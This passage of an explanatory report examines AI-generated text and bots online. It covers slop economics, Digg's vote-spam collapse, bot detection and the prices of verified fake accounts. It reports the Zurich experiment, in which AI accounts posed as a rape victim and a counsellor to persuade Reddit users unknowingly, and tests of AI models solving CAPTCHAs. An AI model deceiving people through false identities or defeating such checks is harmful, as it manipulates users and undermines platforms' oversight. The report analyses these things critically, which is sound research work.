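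Both can be true, because Graphite counts what people publish each month and Visokay and colleagues count everything that is online. If a web of 1,000 human-written pages lost 200 existing pages each year and gained 200 new ones, half of them generated, the generated share would be 10% after one year, 18% after two and 24% after three, even though the generated share of new pages stayed at half. The rise slows each year in this simple model, but the measured rise sped up. Something else must be adding to it, perhaps generated pages that are not articles, or owners who rewrite old pages with AI.

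### Generated posts on LinkedIn and Reddit

Posts on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, are unusually long, which makes AI-generated text easier to detect. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran the detector EditLens on 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. EditLens sorts texts into four classes, from human-written to AI-generated, and it put 23.16% of the posts in the AI-generated class.

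Wu and colleagues also ran EditLens on 109,355 LinkedIn posts from 2012 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it put 6.56% of them in the top class. Practically all of these must be mistakes, so 6.56% can serve as the false positive rate in the formula. If EditLens catches every generated post, the true share is (23.16 − 6.56) / (100 − 6.56), or about 18%. If it catches 90% of them, the share is about 20%. Roughly a fifth of the later posts were therefore mostly machine-written, assuming people's own style has not changed. If people have picked up habits from chatbots, the false positive rate is now higher and the true share is lower.

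A looser definition, which counts any post that AI had a hand in, gives a much less stable result. EditLens put 84.7% of the recent posts outside its class for human-written text, but it also put 58.1% of the old posts there, and people wrote those before ChatGPT. Correcting for these false positives gives a share of 63% if EditLens detects every post involving AI, and 83% if it detects 90% of them. Because the false positive rate is so high, small changes in the assumed detection rate make a large difference to the estimate.

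Wu and colleagues cite another 2026 estimate, that more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts are AI-generated. Their own sample may not represent LinkedIn as a whole, because they found posts partly by looking up what authors had commented on or reacted to, which favours posts that had already attracted attention.

The figures for Reddit are lower and older. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) covers comments from 2022 to 2024 in 51 subreddits (topic communities). La Cava and colleagues found that machine-generated text made up a small share of comments overall, with peaks in particular months. It reached 8.46% of comments in the subreddit for teenagers in February 2023 and 6.33% in one for science questions that July. In the politics subreddit it never rose above 1.28%, which they attribute to people wanting to express their own views there.

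The Reddit study was designed to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some generated text. It counted a comment as generated only if the detector was at least 99% confident, and only if the comment had at least 250 tokens (words or parts of words), which left 9 million of the 38 million comments. Bots that write only one-line replies are therefore excluded. The results are best read as a minimum for long comments before 2025, and they cannot show that Reddit has less generated text today than LinkedIn.

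| Who measured | What they examined | Period | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | About 35%, including AI-assisted |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in a public archive | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages published after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, new and old | August 2026 | 24%, corrected for errors |
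| Wu and colleagues | LinkedIn posts of 50 words or more | June 2025 to February 2026 | 23% flagged; about 18–20% after correction |
| La Cava and colleagues | Long comments in 51 subreddits | 2022–2024 | Monthly peaks of up to 8.46% |

### How much of it do people see?

Most of what people publish online has few readers, so AI text may make up a very different share of what people read than of what they publish. On the open web, its share of what people read is probably lower. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a measure of how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. On the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. On the least central, which include the sites of hair salons, roofers and dog walkers, 27.5% did. The two lowest tiers accounted for about four fifths of the growth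 in AI text since 2021.

Links are only a rough guide to visits, but they show how much the share of AI text in what people read can differ from its share in what is published. If people did 90% of their reading on sites like the most central ones and 10% on sites like the least central, then 13% of the pages they read would contain AI text, about half the published share. Search results show a gap in the same direction. About half of new articles are AI-generated, but The Star cites an October 2025 Graphite analysis in which people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in search.

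Bots may also make up a smaller share of the accounts people interact with than of the platform as a whole. In Ng and Carley's data, about 20% of users were bots, but bots were only 7.3% of the accounts that an average human interacted with through replies, quotes, mentions or reposts. People can also read a bot's post without interacting with it, so the share of bots among the accounts they read could be higher. The X accounts with generated portraits had fewer followers than other accounts, so they probably had a small audience.

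On LinkedIn, by contrast, Wu and colleagues found that posts with more AI writing drew more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts. An increase of 0.1 in a post's AI score, which runs from 0 to 1, went with 1.5% more engagement. Most of the advantage came from the posts being longer and containing fewer links, features that go with more engagement on LinkedIn whoever writes the post. If the site's ranking system favours posts that draw reactions, as such systems commonly do, generated posts may make up a larger share of what users see than of what they publish.

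In a report published in November 2025, the video-software company Kapwing described opening a new YouTube account and scrolling through the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos. It judged 104 of them, or 21%, to be AI-generated. The account had no viewing history, and regular users may see much more or much less AI-generated video because their feeds depend on what they have watched.

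### Why people make AI slop

Not all generated text is slop. The cheesemaker's tidied-up page contains AI writing, but she did not publish it in bulk for money or attention. Slop exists mainly because producing one more item now costs almost nothing.

Suppose an article earns its publisher $2 from advertisements. If a writer charges $50 for it, the publisher loses $48. If a language model writes it for one cent, the publisher makes $1.99, and 10,000 such articles bring in $19,900. Even if only one article in a hundred earns $5 and the rest earn nothing, the average is five cents, which is five times the cost of generating an article. A human writer would stop at that rate, but slop can still be profitable even though generated articles do badly in search.

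The income comes from several sources. Websites carry advertisements, so they try to rank in search results for as many questions as possible. Video and social platforms pay some creators a share of advertising revenue or a bonus that depends on views. Other publishers want an audience they can sell something to. The German researchers found that lotteries and cryptocurrency were common subjects, after politics, among 1,000 of the X accounts with generated portraits. On LinkedIn the reward may be clients or followers, and Wu and colleagues quote a post that promises readers a money-making secret if they comment with the word "TRUST".

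The most-viewed channel in Kapwing's report that published only generated videos was Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about the adventures of a monkey. It had about 2 billion views, and Kapwing estimated that it could earn around $4.25 million a year. That is an outside estimate, since YouTube does not publish what it pays each channel. The most successful channel is also a poor guide to what a typical one earns, but a few visible fortunes may be enough to attract imitators when the videos cost almost nothing to make.

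Wu and colleagues found a milder form of the same incentive among ordinary LinkedIn users by comparing the first and second halves of each user's posting history. Users whose AI use rose noticeably received 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half and posted 10.7% more often. Users whose AI use fell received 6.4% less engagement per post. AI may not have caused all of this, since users whose AI use fell also posted 4.5% more often, and a user who becomes keener to attract attention may both post more and turn to AI for help. Even so, users who see their engagement rise as they use more AI have a reason to continue.

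These motives are relevant to the dead internet theory. Dolezal and colleagues attribute the spread of generated text largely to economic incentives rather than coordination, and the evidence on earnings and engagement fits that view. Many of the people responsible post openly. A consultant who publishes three generated posts a day under her own name is neither a bot nor a sockpuppet, and she would pass any check that she is a real person.

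## What do automated accounts do to an online community?

Digg, a site where people post links and vote on them, closed in March 2026, two months after it reopened to the public. Its chief executive blamed bots above all, though the company had other problems. The bots distorted the site's votes, which they could do without changing anyone's opinion.

### Digg's two months

Digg, founded in 2004, was very popular for some years, then lost ground to its rivals and changed hands several times. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 with Alexis Ohanian, the Reddit co-founder who has complained that much of the internet is dead. They expected trouble with fake users. According to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, the new Digg planned to combine several signs that an account was genuine, and considered asking members of some communities to prove that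 they owned the product under discussion.

Digg opened the public beta, or trial version, of its site on 14 January 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Anyone with a free account could post links and vote on other people's (Popular Science, *Digg is back to take on Reddit*). Spammers arrived within hours. In a letter to users, *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that they came because Digg's links still carried weight with Google, which ranks a page partly by the sites that link to it. A link on Digg might therefore lift a spammer's page in the search results even if no Digg member clicked on it.

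Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts using its own software and detection tools from outside suppliers, but Mezzell wrote that this was not enough. He argued that if users cannot trust that votes and comments are real, "you've lost the foundation a community platform is built on". Reuters reported the layoffs and his explanation on Friday 13 March.

The letter also gives a reason that has little to do with bots, which is that Digg had underestimated the "gravitational pull" of existing platforms. People are loyal to the communities they already have, and their friends have to come along for a move to be worth the effort. In a post on X that Daily Dot quotes, the company attributed the layoffs to not having found "the right product-market fit", meaning that too few people wanted the product.

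Mezzell's letter does not include the number of genuine members Digg had or the share of votes cast by bots, so outsiders cannot tell whether bots or a shortage of members did more damage. An executive whose site has failed also has some reason to blame a problem that affects the whole internet. The two problems probably made each other worse, though. Spammers came for the reputation Digg had earned over two decades, while the members who might have outvoted them had only begun to arrive. Because potential members stayed on Reddit, bots cast a larger share of Digg's votes.

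Digg came back in May 2026 as an AI news site that follows 1,000 researchers, investors and media figures on X, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Rose, now chief executive, has promised to add other subjects later. He did not explain how the site keeps bots out, but its design may stop much of the spam, since opening 10,000 accounts does not help a spammer join a list of 1,000 prominent people. However, ordinary members seem to have far less say in what rises to the top, and having that say was Digg's original attraction.

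### Votes, opinions and advertisements

A site that ranks posts by votes is vulnerable to fake accounts because few members vote on any one post. If a site has 100,000 members and a typical new post gets 30 votes, a spammer can outvote it with about 40 accounts. Early fake votes do the most damage because they move the spammer's link to a page where more members see it, and some of those members vote for it in good faith. They also push an honest post off that page, so it gets fewer votes. The same 40 accounts can then promote the next link or vote down every rival post as it appears.

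In 2010 the liberal news site AlterNet published allegations that conservative activists on a private email list were coordinating their votes on the original Digg to bury stories they disliked. A campaign like that requires people to find one another, agree on targets and vote, whereas one operator with 40 bots can run it alone.

Comments can mislead in a similar way. A reader who sees eight accounts oppose a new cycle lane and four support it will probably conclude that most local people oppose it. If one shopkeeper runs six of the eight, the real count is four people in favour and three against. Misled readers may change their own views, or keep quiet because they think they are outnumbered, but those effects are harder to observe.

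Bots also inflate the view counts that platforms use to sell advertising. If an advertiser pays $10 for 1,000 views and 200 of them come from bots, the advertiser is really paying $12.50 per 1,000 human views. The size of the loss depends on how many ad views come from bots, and estimates of that number are poor.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users, without telling its members or moderators. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the author's mind, even partly, the author awards it a "delta". These awards give the forum a rare public record of successful persuasion.

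*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own short account, describes the procedure. Software picked out new posts that a language model could answer without recent news, and assigned each at random to one of three kinds of reply:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
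- **Community aligned:** the reply came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner after a delay, typically around 15 minutes. A researcher read each comment before it went up.

Post authors awarded deltas to 18.0% of the personalised replies, 16.8% of the generic ones and 9.0% of the community-aligned ones, compared with 2.7% for human commenters. The generic replies succeeded more often than about 98% of regular commenters. The margins of error for the personalised and generic replies overlap almost completely, so personalisation, which intruded most on members' privacy, added almost nothing.

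The Decoder gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of only 7.7%. The comment total probably includes follow-up replies within a conversation, whereas the team's rates are for first replies to a post. A more serious weakness is that the analysis covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts replied to, because the team dropped every post that was later deleted. If authors who found a reply weak or irritating were more likely to delete their posts, the published rates are too high.

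The advantage over humans would probably still hold. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 478 posts earned around 70 deltas. Even if the deleted posts had earned none, that would be 70 deltas in 1,061 posts, or 6.6%, more than twice the human rate.

It is less clear what this advantage means. A delta is a public acknowledgement from someone who came to the forum to hear the other side, so it does not show that the new opinion lasted or that people elsewhere would be as easily persuaded. The accounts also used false identities. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A poster may concede a point to such a person out of respect for their experience, so the delta rate does not separate the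 quality of the arguments from the influence of the false identities. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, examines the use of identity alongside the rhetoric.

The team reported that no member suspected AI. However, Reddit said it had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Both statements can be true, because Reddit can see records that members can't. But *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, points out that if Reddit did know, it is odd that it left the accounts running until the moderators complained.

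### The ethics dispute and the loss of trust

The moderators told members about the experiment in late April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the study would have been impossible if members had known about the AI, and that the subject was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators said they often help researchers who ask first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on anyone. However, researchers can't use archived posts to learn how a live author responds to a bot.

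The team says the university's ethics committee approved the study. A university spokesperson told 404 Media, in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had warned the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. According to the moderators, whom Retraction Watch quotes, the university formally warned the principal investigator but would not block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, so the persuasion figures come only from the team's short summary.

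Whatever the effect on members, the bots certainly took up the time of Reddit's moderators, who are volunteers. Reading 1,783 comments at two minutes each would take them nearly 60 hours, while the operator's software can write another thousand overnight. The moderators must also check many human comments, because they do not yet know which accounts are bots.

The harm to trust is harder to measure. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. One reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article wrote that, if such bots became common, "I at least would become unpersuadable". Another saw no problem, because everyone on the forum is pseudonymous and only the words matter. A third claimed that Reddit was basically 95% bots, which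 is far above any estimate published by researchers.

These opinions, given just after the news broke, do not establish that members of r/ChangeMyView went on to post less or award fewer deltas. But the deception probably harms honest members, because readers who know that a program posed as a rape victim there have a reason to doubt the next person who describes being raped, even though she is probably telling the truth.

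### Does AI change people's minds?

Experiments with willing participants support the Zurich team's claim that language models can out-argue most people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

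The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could produce quickly. After coaching, the experts matched an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. The advantage may therefore be smaller on a forum, where a person can spend an hour on a reply, than in live conversation. However, unlike a human canvasser, a single program can hold thousands of these discussions at once.

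Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to everyday use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

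The eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

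This result does not contradict the Zurich one, because the participants in the two studies were unaware of different things. Kalla's participants knew they were using a chatbot but not that it was trying to persuade them, while the posters on r/ChangeMyView knew the other party wanted to change their minds but not that it was a program. The posters had asked for an argument, which puts them closer to Kalla's open conversation. Most people scrolling through a feed have not asked for one, so the one-point shift is probably the better guide to what a bot can do there.

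A one-point shift among 10 million voters would still be 100,000 people. But to achieve it at Kalla's rate, an operator would have to control the chatbots that all 10 million used for weeks, with no opponent doing the same.

### Foreign influence accounts

Studies of real influence campaigns have mostly found small audiences and weak effects. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023, Nature Communications) studied the Russian accounts that posted on Twitter during the 2016 US presidential campaign. They surveyed about 1,500 American users more than once and linked the answers to the posts that had appeared in those users' feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to these accounts, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, many of whom had presumably already made up their minds. Users saw far more posts from news organisations and American politicians. The study found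 no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

That is good evidence against a large direct effect on individual Twitter users. It does not cover Facebook, where Russian operators were also active, or the scandal's effect on Americans' confidence in their elections. People who learned of Russia's interference may have trusted the result less even if they had never seen a Russian post, much as news of the Zurich experiment could worry Reddit users who had never visited r/ChangeMyView.

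More recent accounts reach few people too. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a report by the US security technology company Two Six Technologies, covers covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The company found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country. The typical account received one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. But in an average year, about 15 of the pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and drew 17 to 22 responses per post, at least 50 times the typical rate. Some of those responses came from other accounts in the same network, which repost what these few accounts write.

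The operators halved their number of posts on X over the period instead of using AI to post more. They also added more pictures and probably used AI to translate, so that pro-Russian accounts now post in a median of six languages, up from two. More of these accounts also go quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep.

Two Six Technologies counted only long-lasting accounts that sometimes posted openly pro-Russian, anti-Ukrainian or pro-Chinese material. It left out throwaway accounts and "deep cover" accounts, which discuss only another country's politics. An operator trying to influence an American debate unnoticed would probably use deep cover accounts, so the study may miss the most effective ones. Responses are also an imperfect measure of reach. Even with generous allowances for both limitations, thousands of accounts that almost nobody answers are unlikely to be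 changing many votes.

### Why votes are easier to move than minds

On the invented site with 100,000 members, 40 accounts could put a link at the top of the page in an afternoon. At the rate Kalla measured, an operator would need to quietly try to persuade all 100,000 members for eight weeks to change the minds of 1,000, or 1%.

Spammers can manipulate a simple voting system more easily than they can change public opinion. The system counts a bot's vote as soon as it arrives, but a person weighs a new argument against existing beliefs, what friends think and what the news reports, and can ignore it altogether. The spammer also has to beat only a small, definite number of votes, whereas public opinion forms in many places at once, most of which the spammer can't reach.

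Bots could cause Digg serious trouble even though the covert accounts on X achieved so little, because Digg's spammers didn't need to persuade readers. A link was useful to them if Google detected it, whereas a propagandist gets nothing from a post that people don't read or believe.

The number of accounts needed also depends on how many real people take part. A post with 20,000 genuine votes takes many accounts to overtake, while the most popular post on a new site or small forum may have only a few dozen votes. Reviews of small businesses are even easier to distort. If a hotel has 20 honest reviews averaging three stars, five fake five-star reviews will raise its average to 3.4.

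## Why can platforms not simply find and remove the bots?

Platforms cannot reliably tell which accounts are bots. If they could, they could delete the harmful ones without asking anything of other users. They have long used puzzles, records of how accounts behave and connect, and software that reads posts, and these defences still catch a great many bots. But several of them relied on programs being worse than people at some task, such as reading distorted letters or writing an original sentence, and AI models can now do both. Platforms can also make accounts more expensive to open, which deters someone who wants 10,000 accounts far more than someone who wants one.

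### Puzzles

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a visitor to a site must solve before opening an account, posting or buying something. Designers chose tasks that were easy for people and hard for programs. Visitors typed distorted letters in early CAPTCHAs, and picked out pictures or dragged a piece into a gap in later ones.

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight AI models on ten types of CAPTCHA. Each model looked at the page, then clicked, typed and dragged as a visitor would. On uncluttered pages, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the puzzles and the weakest solved 9.4%. Four of the eight models copied out distorted text without a mistake, so that kind of puzzle no longer keeps out anyone who can use such a model. On harder versions of five of the puzzles, Opus 4.6's success rate fell to 62%.

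Checking how the visitor solved the puzzle was a stronger defence than making the puzzle harder. For eight of the ten puzzle types, Song and colleagues also ran a version that accepted a right answer only if the clicks and drags leading to it looked plausible. Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 88% to 24% across those eight types, and from 98% to 10% on the slider puzzle alone. The best model under these rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 45% of the time.

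A 45% pass rate is still useful to a spammer, because a program with three tries will get through at least once about 83% of the time. The site therefore has to limit attempts, which also shuts out people who keep failing because they have poor sight or an unsteady hand. Song and colleagues published the test in June 2026, and newer models will probably do better. A CAPTCHA also stops the AI agent a genuine customer has sent to buy a ticket.

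### Addresses, devices and taps

A platform can see each account's internet address and some details of the phone or computer it uses. Fifty accounts that sign in from one phone probably have one owner. This signal doesn't depend on what the accounts write, so better writing doesn't hide it.

Blocking an IP address can also block people unconnected to the bot, because mobile phone companies send many customers' traffic through the same address. AI agents have also made addresses less useful for detecting bots. An agent may run in its owner's browser, on the owner's laptop and home connection, so the platform sees the same address and device whether the owner or the agent is posting.

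To detect bots, X now checks whether a human is tapping the screen, according to the trade site IT Voice. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, advised developers to stop all unofficial bot experiments and use the platform's official programming interface. A tap shows that somebody is holding the phone, but not that this person wrote the post. People who use voice control or other disability aids might also fail the check.

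### Text and account history

Spam bots used to be recognizable by their repeated templates, odd grammatical mistakes, and posts stuffed with links and hashtags. These patterns came from the cheap tools that operators used, and text from a language model doesn't have them. In one sign of the change, tweets by three language models scored just below the threshold for a bot on Ng and Carley's detector.

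Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested how well a detector could identify bots without using text. The study used 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One detector used only the profile description and a sample tweet. Another used only the account's history and profile settings, such as its age, its numbers of followers and posts, and the digits in its user name. Each detector's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen bot as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human, so guessing would score 50%. The text detector scored 83.0%, the history detector 97.7%, and a detector that used both 98.1%.

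On accounts held back for testing, the text detector wrongly flagged 13.0% of the people and missed 32.2% of the bots, while the history detector wrongly flagged 3.4% and missed 11.8%.

Katyal then altered the bots' tweets to look more human by trimming links, hashtags and capital letters, and the text detector's score fell from 84.2% to 78.5%. When Katyal replaced the measurements of the bots' text with values typical of humans, the score fell to 46.6%, worse than guessing. The history detector stayed at 98.1% throughout because it does not use the tweets.

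Several things make the history detector look better than it would be today. The data date from 2017 and 2018, and Katyal imitated a language model's rewriting with simple rules instead of using one. Human reviewers had decided which accounts were bots by looking at their profiles, so the detector may have partly learned what those reviewers looked for. The people in the data were also unusually prominent, since 46% had a verified badge, which Twitter then gave mainly to public figures. X now sells the badge, so it is a much weaker sign that an account is human.

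Honest newcomers are especially likely to be mistaken for bots. The average human account in the data was more than six years old, and the average bot almost four, so somebody who joined last week and has three followers looks more like the bots than the people. Account history is hard to fake, but new users don't have any, and operators who can afford it buy old accounts. Katyal suggests that platforms could catch these purchased accounts by looking for sudden changes, such as a quiet hobbyist's account starting to post coordinated political messages.

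Other researchers combine text with behaviour. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) records each account's activity as a string of letters, with one letter each for original posts, reposts and replies, then compresses the string like a computer file. A bot that always posts, reposts and replies in the same order produces a string that shrinks much more than most people's, which are less regular. The detector also uses profile details and the results of two programs that look for AI-generated text. It was 98.46% accurate on one collection of bots run by language models and 97.50% on another.

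Both figures probably overstate how well the detector works. The first collection compares bots from 2023 with human accounts that mostly come from data gathered in 2019 or earlier, so the detector could do well partly by telling old accounts from newer ones. The second comes from a simulated social network. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that using language models as detectors has raised scores by up to 9 percentage points on a Twitter benchmark from 2022. Language models therefore help the platforms too, but that benchmark was published before ChatGPT's release made bots that use them common.

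### Links between accounts

An account that looks innocent on its own may look suspicious when compared with others. If 300 new accounts follow one another and promote the same shop, they probably belong together, even if each writes well. Language models have made it harder to link accounts by their wording, because the accounts no longer need to post the same sentence. A shared destination is harder to hide, because a fraudster's accounts must eventually send victims to whoever collects the money.

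In *TBTrackerX*, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues (2026) studied bots on X that reply to posts containing certain keywords and try to sell illicit products or obtain people's financial details. They set up a trap account and collected 4,452 replies from 2,647 bots, an average of fewer than two per bot. A platform that judges accounts one by one would therefore have little evidence against each. The bots posted in bursts lasting between 15 seconds and 5 minutes, and went quiet after a campaign's peak. The researchers also found fake followers and "masters" that several bots shared, which showed that the accounts were working together.

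Platforms can also mistake real people for bots when they look at links between accounts. Members of a fan club or a trade union follow one another, and may all post about the same event within minutes.

### Can people spot them?

Most people can't reliably tell a language model's writing from a person's. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions came from a person or a language model. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements about news texts, and their ratings of human and machine writing overlapped almost completely.

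Readers who recognise AI text somewhat better than chance are still not much help in finding bots on a forum. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on how well people recognise AI-generated content, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. If readers did as well on a forum with 900 people and 100 bots, they would correctly accuse 57 bots and wrongly accuse 324 people.

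Talking with an account doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell whether it is a bot. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024) cites an experiment in which people and bots talked on a social platform, and participants correctly identified whether others were people or bots only 42% of the time.

Some readers are much better than average at spotting AI-generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites a study in which people who used language models daily for writing identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and pointed to specific clues in the text. Groups may also do better than individuals. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of a Reddit community that tries to identify AI-generated media, cites evidence that crowds do better when they can see a detector's verdict. But a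 platform can't count on having such readers in every conversation, and people who make confident accusations aren't necessarily good at detection.

Reddit plans to treat users' comments that call out suspected bots as evidence, according to PPC Land (2026). Critics pointed out that people could use such accusations to cause trouble for members whose views they dislike. One commenter said Instagram had wrongly classed her as a bot, and that she did not get her account back even after sending videos of herself.

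### What removal figures leave out

Reddit removes an average of about 100,000 bot accounts a day, often before any user sees their posts. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, published the figure in March 2026. PPC Land later added a note that it reflected a long-standing operation, not an increase.

The number of bots a platform removes doesn't show how many remain. If spammers open 100,000 accounts a day on one site and the site removes them all within a day, it never has more than about 100,000 bots. If they open 110,000 a day on another site, which removes 100,000, that site reports the same number of removals but has 3.65 million more bots by the end of the year. A rise in removals can also mean either better detection or more bots. To find out how many remain, a platform has to examine a random sample of the accounts still open.

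In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026) collected Bier's posts about the campaign. He wrote that most of the accounts posted "thought-leadership slop about artificial intelligence" to gain followers and attract paid promotion from AI companies. One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the last one. Bier said X took 12 to 18 hours to respond. Even at that speed, 40 methods would have given the spammer 20 to 30 days of posting.

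The campaign also caught at least one person by mistake, whom X reinstated about 12 hours after an appeal. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026) quotes another user who welcomed the removals but wrote that "it feels like there are millions more left". That is one user's impression, and the number of accounts removed doesn't show how many bots remain.

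A month later, X announced that it had found a network of about 200,000 accounts that it suspected of being Chinese, and said it suspends accounts that break its rules on authenticity. Only 200 of the accounts were posting about AI data centres raising American electricity bills. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* notes that X did not say what the rest were posting about. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether they were spreading propaganda, selling things or lying idle. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* adds that X gave no details of the operators, their ties to China or how many people saw the posts.

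X removed another 13,000 accounts in October, before the US midterm elections, and linked them to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). The totals of 42,000 in July, 200,000 in August and 13,000 in October each cover a different operation, and X chose which to announce, so they don't show that the number of bots on X rose and then fell.

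### Mixed incentives

Platforms have commercial reasons to remove bots. Advertisers pay to reach people, and companies that buy Reddit's data want human opinions. But a stricter detector also removes more real customers, and bots add to the posts, replies and views that make a site look busy.

Advertisers may also bear some of the cost of bots that platforms don't remove. LevelFields, an investment research firm, sued Reddit in 2024 over automated clicks on its advertisements. The judge dismissed the case that December, finding that Reddit's promise to use "reasonable means" applied to delivering advertisements, not to billing for fraudulent clicks. Reddit filters out invalid traffic and has outside firms measure the results, but a company has less reason to prevent fake clicks if it can bill for them.

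AI products make the problem harder. In February 2026, when Bier was promising new measures against AI bots, Social Media Today pointed out that X's own Grok chatbot suggests what to say when a user writes a post. Some of the spammers in July used Grok to write their replies until X blocked that method. Platforms may also profit from posts written with AI, since Wu and colleagues found that such posts drew more engagement on LinkedIn.

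In August X opened a programming interface that lets businesses create chatbot accounts to take bookings and answer questions about orders (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). A café's bot can take a customer's order by private message and pass it to the staff. Each account has a label naming the business that owns it. In September X began to reward users for showing what its own Grok Bot could do (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches Grok Bot rewards program to showcase AI utility*).

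Bier's campaign was against bots that pose as people, so the café's bot doesn't contradict it. The Grok button is harder to reconcile with the campaign. A user who accepts Grok's suggestions for fifty replies a day is a real person, but fills the site with much the same text as a reply bot. Reddit has stated its policy more plainly. It will label permitted bots and remove harmful ones, but it won't police AI-written text across the site as long as a human is behind the account. Huffman remarked that people were already posting low-quality content before AI.

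### What a fake account costs

Whether a spam account is profitable depends on how long it survives and how much it cost to open. Suppose an account earns two cents a day until the platform removes it. If it cost ten cents to open, it makes a profit after five days. If it cost $4.93, it would have to survive for more than eight months. A platform that can't find bots any faster can still make many of them unprofitable by raising the price of an account.

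Most platforms already require new users to enter a code sent to a phone number, which makes bot accounts more expensive because numbers cost money. Vendors have responded by receiving these codes on banks of thousands of SIM cards and selling them one at a time. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The table adds the cost of 40 accounts, enough to outvote a typical new post on the invented site with 100,000 members.

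| Country or platform | Average price of one verification | Cost of 40 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $197.20 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $129.60 |
| United States | $0.26 | $10.40 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $4.00 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $3.20 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $40.80 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $35.60 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | $4.40 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | $4.00 |

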